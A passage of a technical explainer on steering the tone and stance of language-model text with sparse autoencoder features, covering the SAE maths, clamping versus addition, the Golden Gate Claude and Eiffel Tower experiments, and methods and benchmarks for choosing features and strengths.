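# Controlling the Tone and Stance of Generated Text with Sparse Autoencoder Features, Compared with Prompts, Guided Decoding and Reward Training

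## What are tone and stance, and where can a model's text be controlled?

Controllable text generation means making a language model write text that meets a chosen condition, such as a cheerful manner or the absence of insults, without making the text worse in other ways. Developers mostly do this by giving the model instructions or training it further. Since about 2023 researchers have also been able to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a concept a person can recognise. Software can then turn a single feature up or down while the model writes.

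Tone is the manner of a text (warm, formal, blunt, cheerful), apart from what the text claims. Stance is the position that a text takes on a question, including whether it agrees with the user. Suppose a user writes that the town should close its main street to cars, and asks a chat model for its view. The model could answer in any of these ways:

| | For the closure | Against the closure |
|---|---|---|
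| **Warm** | "What a lovely idea! I'd close it. People linger where they can stroll, and the shops will be glad of them." | "I can see how much you care about this street. I'd still keep it open, because some of your neighbours can't reach the shops without a car." |
| **Curt** | "Close it. Foot traffic helps shops." | "Keep it open. Some residents need a car to shop." |

Moving along a row changes the stance and leaves the tone roughly the same, and moving down a column does the reverse. A developer who wants a friendlier assistant wants to move from the bottom row to the top within the same column. If the assistant becomes warmer but also starts agreeing with whatever the user proposes, its stance has changed too, which is a fault.

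In their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between control, which concerns how text conveys information, and a model's knowledge and reasoning. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sentiment, a common target in work on control, mixes tone with stance, since a positive film review is both cheerful in manner and in favour of the film. A hedge such as "perhaps" also affects both, softening the sentence and weakening its claim.

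### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by adding one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(text) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Liang and colleagues define controlled generation as making each token's probability depend on a condition C, such as "warm", as well as on the preceding tokens. Control methods differ in how they introduce C.

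Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations holds 4,096 numbers (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a change at layer 15 carries forward into every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

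After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the latest token into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to the second logit would swap the probabilities.

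Finally, the software samples a token, either drawing it at random according to the probabilities or taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less predictable. The software adds the new token to the text, and the whole computation runs again. Early tokens therefore strongly affect the rest of the text, especially its stance. Once a reply has opened with "Yes", the model computes every later token from text that includes that word.

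### Four places to intervene

Each of the four methods in common use acts at a different point in this process.

A prompt changes the model's input. The developer describes the wanted tone or stance in text placed before the user's request, and the model processes both together.

Feature steering changes the activations while the model generates text. Software adds a feature's direction to the residual stream or subtracts it, and a multiplier sets the strength. The prompt and the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) stay the same.

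Classifier-guided decoding changes the output probabilities. A second model scores possible continuations for the desired attribute, and the software makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In reward-based training, developers have the model write many replies, score them with a reward or ask judges which they prefer, and update the weights to make replies like the better ones more likely.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

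Feature steering needs features, and neurons were the obvious candidates. Each layer of a network contains thousands of these units, which each output a single number. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many seemed not to. In the most famous case, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuronScope* that neurons responding to several distinct concepts are widespread in language models.

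The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a network represents far more features than it has neurons, and it does so by encoding them in overlapping directions of the same space. Turning up one neuron would then bring several unrelated concepts along with the wanted one. (Cammarata now thinks the field misread this evidence, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.)

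An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes an activation x and computes two things:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting list z is much longer than x, and each entry gives the strength of one feature for that token. The second line, the decoder, computes x̂, an approximation of x, from z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the residual stream, so x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. Some papers call the entries of z "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is thought to represent.

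In the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3-8B, for example, x has 4,096 entries and z has about 65,000, of which the SAE keeps either 50 or 100 and sets the rest to zero. For a token in a letter of apology, the active features might include one for regret and one for addressing the reader directly, along with others for grammar and punctuation.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small over a very large number of activations:

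loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for each active feature. With λ at zero, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, and there would be little reason to expect any single feature to be meaningful. If λ were too high, the SAE would drop information that the model needs. The loss has no term for warmth, disagreement or any other concept, so researchers have to inspect a given SAE to find out whether it contains a usable feature for a given tone.

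The number of active features is awkward to train on because it changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. The first SAEs used the sum of the feature strengths instead, with a σ that zeroes only negative values. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the two designs that have largely replaced this approach. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features for each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any value below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Both designs better separate which features are active from how strong they are. Steering depends on strength too, since a feature's usual strength is a natural guide to how far to turn it up.

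He and colleagues trained SAEs on small Qwen3 models and measured the quality of the reconstruction in two ways. The first measure is the share of the variation in x that x̂ captures. The second is how much worse the model gets at predicting text when x̂ replaces x. Going from 80 active features to 160 barely changed the first measure but generally improved the second, which suggests that an SAE can score well on the first and still lose something that the model uses. A larger dictionary was not always better. On the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, SAEs with 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with 16,000. He and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into several narrow ones. Splitting can make tone harder to control, since "warm" may turn up as several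 features, each covering one sort of warmth.

### Labels and public collections

SAE features have numbers but no names. Qwen3-8B alone has more than two million features, about 65,000 at each of 36 layers, so researchers use another language model to name them. In the procedure *Qwen-Scope* describes, they collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, show them to a stronger model, and ask it for a short description of what the passages share. That description becomes the feature's label, which people can search.

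Such a label describes what activates the feature, but steering relies on what the feature does to the output, which can be different. Shone and Dunlap give an example from neurons, which researchers label in much the same way. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found the same problem with SAE features when they looked for ones that control which language a model writes in. Many of the features that were highly active on text in the target language did not raise the logits of words in that language, and seemed to respond to things like punctuation and whitespace.

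A newer method can also produce descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that an outside contributor has already used this method to explain SAE features.

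Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computing, so most people who want to steer start from a published collection. Neuronpedia, an open platform where anyone can browse features and try steering with them, hosts most of the well-known ones. The main recent releases are these (model sizes are in parameters, the number of weights):

| Collection | Models | Where the SAEs sit | Features per SAE | Chat models? |
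|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion | every layer, at three points in each | 16,000 or 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | yes, at every size |
| Qwen-Scope, from Alibaba | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion | residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | only Qwen3.5-27B |
| 14 SAEs that Neuronpedia added by June 2026 | Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | residual stream, one layer per model | 32,000 to 131,000 | some |

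Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and by late January Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million of its features. The last column of the table matters most here, because the text people want to make warmer or less agreeable usually comes from a chat model. McDougall et al. first trained their SAEs on the plain Gemma models, then trained them further on the chat versions' own replies to prompts from public chat datasets. He et al. worked on the chat versions of Qwen3 but used text from educational web pages, and they had not released their weights as of June 2026.

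Neuronpedia also lists an SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, from the interpretability company Goodfire, and a set for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Individuals now train their own too, such as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* from autumn 2026. It covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, but it was trained on computer code, so it is an unpromising place to look for tone. Although the number of collections is growing, the DeepMind team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

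### How researchers score control

A method that makes every reply warm is useless if the replies stop making sense. Liang and colleagues therefore ask that text meet the condition and keep its quality, which includes fluency, helpfulness and diversity. One of their examples is a request for advice on growing tomatoes. The reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" is on topic but not fluent. A fluent, friendly paragraph about something else would fail to follow the request. Studies of steering often score how well a reply follows the request separately.

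The simplest way to score the attribute is to look for set phrases. In a test of steering towards refusal, He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry". This method is quick and repeatable, but it would also count a helpful reply that opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your father". A phrase list is almost useless for tone. A trained classifier works better, although it detects only the attribute it was trained on.

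Most recent work uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the text against written instructions. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents find features, show a careful version. For each prompt the model writes three replies: one without steering, one with the chosen feature turned up, and one with a push of the same size in a random direction. The judge, GPT-4o, sees the three without being told which is which. It rates each from 0 to 4 for how far it expresses the target concept, and again from 0 to 4 for how well it still follows the instruction, and it flags text that has broken down. The steering score is

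100 × (rating with the feature − the higher of the other two ratings) / 4

with negative results set to zero. If the steered replies average 3.0 for the concept, the plain ones 0.4 and the randomly pushed ones 0.6, the feature scores 60. The random push is there because any large disturbance changes the text somehow, and a feature should get credit only for what its own direction adds.

This score measures only the presence of the concept. A reply that ignored the question and kept repeating the concept could score very well, so Tan and colleagues also report instruction-following and broken text. When a steering result is a single number, it is worth checking which of these measures it includes.

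LLM judges tend to give longer replies higher scores, and can do the same for text from models like themselves. When they compare two replies, the result can depend on which comes first. Small changes in the grading instructions also change the scores. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order help with some of these problems. Running the judge twice, as Tan and colleagues do, shows whether it is consistent, but only a comparison with human ratings would show whether it is consistently wrong. This comparison is hard for tone, because people also disagree about what counts as warm. For stance, a particular danger is that the judge scores friendliness as agreement, and so reports a change of position when only the tone has changed.

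Researchers can at least check stance without a judge. They ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the logits for "Yes" and "No" with and without the intervention. This gives an exact number, but only for one-word answers. A model that answers "No" may still argue the other side in an essay.

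## How does turning a feature up or down change the text?

To steer with a feature, software moves the activation x at one layer along the feature's decoder direction, d. The model then computes its remaining layers from the result, x′. There are two usual ways to decide how far to move x.

### Adding and clamping

The simpler way is addition:

x′ = x + αd

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α turns the feature down. Addition uses only d, so the software doesn't need the rest of the SAE once someone has picked a feature.

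Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value α, whatever its strength z would have been. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They encode x with the SAE, replace the feature's entry with α, and decode the edited list. This alone would replace x with the SAE's approximation x̂ and lose whatever the SAE fails to capture, which in their case was up to 35% of the variation in x. They therefore compute the reconstruction error, x − x̂, before the edit and add it back afterward.

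Adding the error back makes clamping simpler than it sounds. Each feature contributes its strength times its direction, so changing one entry from z to α changes the decoded result by (α − z)d. Then

x′ = x̂ + (α − z)d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z)d

The approximation cancels out, so clamping is the same as addition, except that the amount added varies from token to token. Where the feature is inactive, z is zero and the two operations are identical. Where the feature is already active, clamping adds less. If z is above α, clamping turns the feature down even when the aim is to turn it up. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of making a model's replies include a given concept, tested a version of clamping that leaves the feature unchanged when z is above α and found no significant difference.

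Adding zero to a feature's activation changes nothing, but clamping the activation to zero switches the feature off. Clamping it to a negative value pushes it in the opposite direction, to a value the encoder could never produce, though this can still have a sensible effect. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on errors in computer code. When they clamped it to three times its usual maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

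### A worked example

Suppose activations have three numbers instead of thousands. The current activation is x = (2, 1, 0), and a "warm" feature has the direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a current strength of z = 0.5. Clamping the feature to 5 means a push of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5:

x′ = (2, 1, 0) + 4.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3.7, 3.6)

Suppose also that no layers follow, so the model goes straight to the logits. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the sum of the products of matching entries in that vector and the activation. Let "wonderful" have the output vector (0, 0.5, 0.5) and "adequate" have (1, 0.2, 0). Before steering, their logits are 0.5 and 2.2. Afterwards they are 3.65 and 2.74. If the model has to choose between these two words, the softmax gives:

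| Intervention | Activation | Chance of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 15% |
| Clamp to 5 | (2, 3.7, 3.6) | 71% |
| Add 5 | (2, 4, 4) | 77% |
| Clamp to 0 | (2, 0.7, −0.4) | 12% |

Switching the feature off has little effect here because it was barely active. To make this model noticeably colder in tone, the software would have to set the feature to a negative value.

With only two words, a stronger push always makes "wonderful" more likely, but adding a third word can change that. Suppose the third word, "ecstatic", has the output vector (−3, 1, 1), which makes it very unlikely at first but lines up better with d than "wonderful" does. A push of 4.5 now raises "wonderful" from 15% to 67%, but a push of 10 leaves it at only 18%, because "ecstatic" has risen to 82%. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified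 model, most tokens follow the same pattern as "wonderful", with a probability that rises with strength, peaks and then falls, while a few tokens keep becoming more likely. The paper also reports this pattern in real language models. It studies difference-in-means vectors (the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another) rather than SAE features, but the arithmetic after the push is the same.

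### What later layers add

In a real model, steering changes the residual stream at an intermediate layer. The change carries forward, and it also alters what each later layer computes. A "warm" direction can therefore lead to a friendly opening or an exclamation mark even if it doesn't directly raise the scores of those tokens.

Later layers may also counteract the steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies cases where Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, corrects itself while being steered. To find features linked to this self-correction, the researchers compared ordinary replies with replies shuffled onto the wrong prompts. The results were mixed, with about half of the features more active on off-topic text and about half less active.

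The model also normalises the activation, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer and again before computing the logits. In the example, a push of 100 gives (2, 61, 80). The first entry, which carried the preference for "adequate", falls from 89% of the activation's length to 2%, so almost nothing of the original activation is left after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength grows, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering direction, not on the prompt. This helps explain why a model under very strong steering stops answering the question.

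### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Most studies steer a layer near the middle of the model. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words, and those in late layers to the word the model is about to write, so the middle seems the best place to look for abstract features such as tone or stance. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs there for that reason. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering middle and late layers favoured words closer in meaning to the target than steering early layers did. In practice, the choice is often limited to layers for which someone has already trained an SAE.

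Templeton and colleagues steer the feature at every token position in both the prompt and the reply. Others steer it only in the prompt, which still changes the reply because the model attends to the prompt's altered activations as it generates text.

Strength is the hardest of the three to set. Too little leaves the text unchanged, while too much makes the model bring the concept into everything and then start repeating itself. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and found that ±100 times typically left the model repeating one token forever. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested vectors built from example texts, the wanted trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout as strength increased. A minority of traits to do with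 formatting or style did better with stronger steering, which is mildly encouraging for tone.

Steering strength has no standard scale. To produce fearful text with directions of length 1, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) used a strength of 30 for Gemma 2 2B but only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even within one open model, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a replication of Anthropic's steering, found that steering quality depended on the feature and the layer as well as the strength.

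People therefore find a feature's strength by trial and error. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a procedure that is easy to copy. For each practice prompt, the software starts at a strength of 15, checks the output for repetition, and lowers the strength by one until the repetition stops. The feature's setting is the average of the final strengths across the prompts. This method looks for the strongest setting that avoids repetition, which may well be stronger than necessary for a pleasant tone.

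### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration of feature steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature came from an SAE with 34 million features and responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Anthropic then put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours.

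The demo model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some examples. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it hadn't told the model to play a part or trained it further, and called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

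The change touched only one feature, but its effect on the text was imprecise because the bridge came up whether or not it was relevant. This worked well for a public demo. Controlling tone is harder because it requires changing how every sentence sounds without changing what it is about.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

People outside Anthropic had no access to the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they could repeat the experiment only on other models. One replication tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller chat model, obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. The experimenters picked a feature at layer 15 of 32 whose strongest activations were all on passages about the tower. Its highest activation in the training data was 4.77. Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum would have meant strengths of roughly 25 to 50, but almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish.

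The right strength also depended on the prompt. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it answered with repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, it gave a reply with at most a faint French flavour at 8 and didn't mention the tower until 11.

The experimenters tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. An LLM judge gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the tower, following the instruction and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. The model behaved normally up to a certain strength. Above that, the tower began to appear in replies, and fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At even higher strengths, the replies no longer included the tower, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was about half the typical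 length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's maximum, and the usable range around it was narrow.

On 400 further prompts, the best setting averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score was 0.44, well below all three averages, which means many replies scored zero on at least one measure. The unsteered model scored 1.67 with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model was better on every measure, though it tended to mention the tower perfunctorily.

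The experimenters then tried to close the gap. Sampling at a lower temperature and penalizing tokens the model had already used made the text noticeably more fluent. Clamping the feature, instead of adding the same value, made the text mention the tower more often without lowering the other ratings.

*AxBench* had found the opposite, that clamping does worse than addition. Across 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, clamping averaged about 0.09 on a similar combined score and addition averaged 0.165, though clamping did better on the larger model than on the smaller. The Eiffel Tower experimenters suggest that clamping might overcome other features that suppress the tower. The formula for clamping doesn't fit this explanation very well, because z is never negative, so clamping to a value can't push harder than adding that value. The two differ only where the feature is already active, typically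 because the text has just mentioned the tower, and there clamping pushes less. Perhaps that keeps some replies from getting stuck in a loop, but nobody has checked. In any case, a result for one concept in one model is weak evidence against an average over 500 concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains its steering vectors and applies them only to the prompt, found no essential difference between the two operations. The choice between them probably matters less than getting the strength right.

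Finally, the experimenters tried steering several features at once. Templeton and colleagues suspected that steering needs such unnaturally high values because a concept normally activates a group of related features, and steering moves only one of them. If so, moving the group together should work better. The experimenters found 19 Eiffel Tower features and used an optimiser to search for a good strength for each of the eight in the middle layers. The combined score barely improved. Replies became a little more fluent but mentioned the tower slightly less. The features may have been near-duplicates, or the optimiser may have missed the best settings because the scores were very noisy. Even with all these changes, the steered model did worse than the one with the system prompt.

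### Steering only some of the tokens

Addition pushes every token equally, including those that already sound right. Eshraghi and colleagues asked whether it would be better to save the push for the tokens that need it. Their formula adds a switch m to the usual one:

x′ = x + mαd, where m is 1 for tokens to steer and 0 for the rest

In one study, researchers steer the model along a direction that combines ten SAE features. They steer only a fixed share of tokens and compare rules for choosing them. One rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation already points in that direction and selects the tokens whose activations point that way least.

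Their other rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent history into account, rather like a thermostat. For each token it computes the shortfall e between a target level and the current alignment, and a running average ē of the shortfall over roughly the last five tokens. It then steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + 1.0 · e + 0.2 · ē

limited to between 0 and 1, with p₀ set so that the overall share comes out right. A passage that keeps drifting off tone gets more pushes than one that slips for a single word.

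Eshraghi and colleagues tested the rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards fear, towards sadness and away from toxic language. At the smallest shares of tokens steered, the two rules changed the text two to three times as much as steering the same number of tokens at random. Steering about half the tokens with CLABS produced 89–92% of the emotional shift from steering all of them. The table shows how steering Gemma away from toxicity affected the general quality of its replies to ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower usually means more fluent. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, rated a reply better than the unsteered model's.

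| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 23.0 | – |
| Prompt | none | 23.5 | 42% |
| Steering throughout | all | 41.2 | 43% |
| Random choice | half | 30.2 | 50% |
| CFP | half | 24.5 | 57% |
| CLABS | half | 23.9 | 56% |

Choosing the tokens well clearly beats choosing them at random. The memory in CLABS seems to add little here, since the difference between CLABS and CFP is within the margin of error. It's less clear how much better either rule is than ordinary steering, because every method used the same strength. Steering every token more weakly might also have kept the text fluent, but the comparison didn't test that. Prompting was also at a disadvantage because both models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions.

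### What counts as the same strength?

A fair comparison of two steering methods has to hold their strength equal. One way is to give both pushes the same length, but pushes of equal length can have very different effects. In the worked example, a push of 4.5 along d raised the probability of "wonderful" from 15% to 71%, while a push of 4.5 along (0, 0.8, −0.6) would lower it from 15% to 12%. Another way is to match the pushes by how much they change the output. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one set of probabilities is from another.

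Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that this choice can change the result. They took pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are", and copied the strengths of a few SAE features from one sentence into the other to see whether this changed which word the model ranked higher. They did this once with strengths from the SAE's own encoder and once with strengths refitted to the same activations by another method, and compared the effects.

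In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version flipped which word the model preferred on 175 of 304 new inputs. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the refitted version to the same total length, it failed to flip 11 of those 175 and flipped one other. When they scaled it to the same KL divergence, it gave the same preference as the encoder's version on every input. So the choice of scale affects whether the two versions appear to differ in which word the model prefers.

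KL matching isn't always the better control, though. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", the two versions agreed most closely when Zhang and colleagues matched the length of the push separately at each token, less closely with KL matching, and least closely when they matched the total length. The test covers only the next word in template sentences, not the tone of a whole reply. KL matching also requires running the model repeatedly on the prompt being tested, so it suits researchers comparing interventions better than developers who have to fix a strength in advance.

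## How is the right feature found?

A feature's label describes what activates it, and its effect on the output can be different, as with the "John" neuron. So searching the labels, the obvious way to find a feature, can lead to the wrong one. Someone who wants a more formal model might search Neuronpedia for "formal", pick a likely result and increase its activation without making the output more formal.

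*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that a feature that is active on a word does not always make the model write that word. Feature 9508, at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, is active on "primary". When the feature was turned up a little, the model continued "She saw a" with an ordinary sentence about a woman in black clothes, but when it was turned up a lot, the model wrote "school" over and over. The model seems to have carried on as if it had just read "primary", so the feature detects the word without producing it. In contrast, a "hair" feature at layer 22 led the model to write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

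The same thing could easily happen with tone. A feature that is active on angry letters might make a chat model apologise, as though it were answering one.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. They first use a shortcut called the logit lens to work out which words a feature should promote if no further layers followed. They normalise the feature's decoder direction, convert it into logits, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

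The input score compares those 20 tokens with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and find the most active token in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are among the 20

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the feature far up. They then look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest:

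P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a token that has become likely, r is much smaller than |V|, so the score is close to the rise in probability. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

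Few features have both high input scores and high output scores. In samples of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in roughly the last third. Features in the middle layers, where most people steer, tended to score low on both. They may still be useful, because a middle-layer feature can act through later layers and may end up promoting words that aren't on its list.

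To see whether the output score helps in practice, Arad and colleagues used it to filter 500 concepts from *AxBench* at each of two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the concept, instruction-following and fluency:

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| New run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

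The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the published result. Compared with the new unfiltered run, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 but only 1.2 at layer 31, where most of the gain appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that this earlier gain may have arisen because they drew different instructions or because the LLM judge is unstable.

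The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test. It can show that some features steer well, but it doesn't help a developer who wants one of the missing concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept. Its own filter is an LLM judge that reads descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the area under this curve was 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter. The gain over no filter was 23.2%. If both percentages refer to the same area, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter, so I wouldn't assume that it helps on every model and layer.

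### Do the best-explained features steer best?

A clear label could still be a sign that a feature is useful for steering, even if the label describes only the input that activates it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

The interpretability scores came from an LLM judge. The judge reads 15 short passages, most of which strongly activate a feature, and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to guess which of 14 new passages activate the feature, and the score is the share it gets right. Steering utility was measured by the *AxBench* score. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.298, a weak positive link. τ is 1 if the more interpretable of two SAEs always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if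 there is no relationship.

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were obscuring the picture. They therefore proposed a way to find the effective ones, Δ Token Confidence. It measures how much a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token:

C = −(average log-probability of the k most likely tokens)

ΔC = C with steering − C without steering

They use k = 1, so only the most likely token counts. Suppose that token has a probability of 40% before steering. If the top token's probability is 80% afterwards, C falls from 0.92 to 0.22 and ΔC is about −0.7. If it is only 10% afterwards, ΔC is about +1.4. Features near zero barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues pick from the two extremes:

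| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports this as a 52.52% improvement over the output score. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over no selection. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, Δ Token Confidence improved the score by 146% and the output score improved it by 75%, a difference of 71 points. Dividing the result for Δ Token Confidence by the result for the output score gives smaller gains of about 41%, 37% and 13%.

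Even this may be partly luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several sets of top-ranked features for each SAE, some of them very small, and kept whichever steered best. ΔC also doesn't take the concept into account. It finds features that affect the output, but someone who wants a particular tone still has to check what each feature does.

After Wang and colleagues selected features this way, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. Kendall's τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported −0.07, but that was the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. Choosing the most interpretable 10% of features lowered the steering score by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B,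 but raised it by 10% on Qwen2.5 3B.

Wang and colleagues blame SAE training, which doesn't reward control over the output. This seems right to me, but a good steering feature might also be hard to explain for two other reasons.

Tone is especially hard for the judge to identify. A feature for formality should be active in formal writing on any subject, so the passages that activate it most strongly may have no topic in common. The judge is shown only about 21 tokens of each passage, which is often too little to recognise a tone. A symbol that appears in every passage is much easier to notice. Wang and colleagues found a feature for the symbol π that had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero.

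The other reason is that the steering judge checks the text against the feature's own label, and a vague label is easy to satisfy. One of the paper's examples of a helpful but poorly explained feature has the label "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". The feature scored 1.32 for steering, and its sample output is a sentence about The Body Shop planning to open a branch. Almost any sentence would match that label. The gap between interpretability and utility is probably real, since the π feature clearly failed to steer, but vague labels may make it look larger than it is.

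### Starting from contrasting texts

Instead of starting from labels, a developer can start from examples of the wanted text and look for features that are more active on them than on other text. (Labelled examples can also be used to name the features in the first place, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026).)

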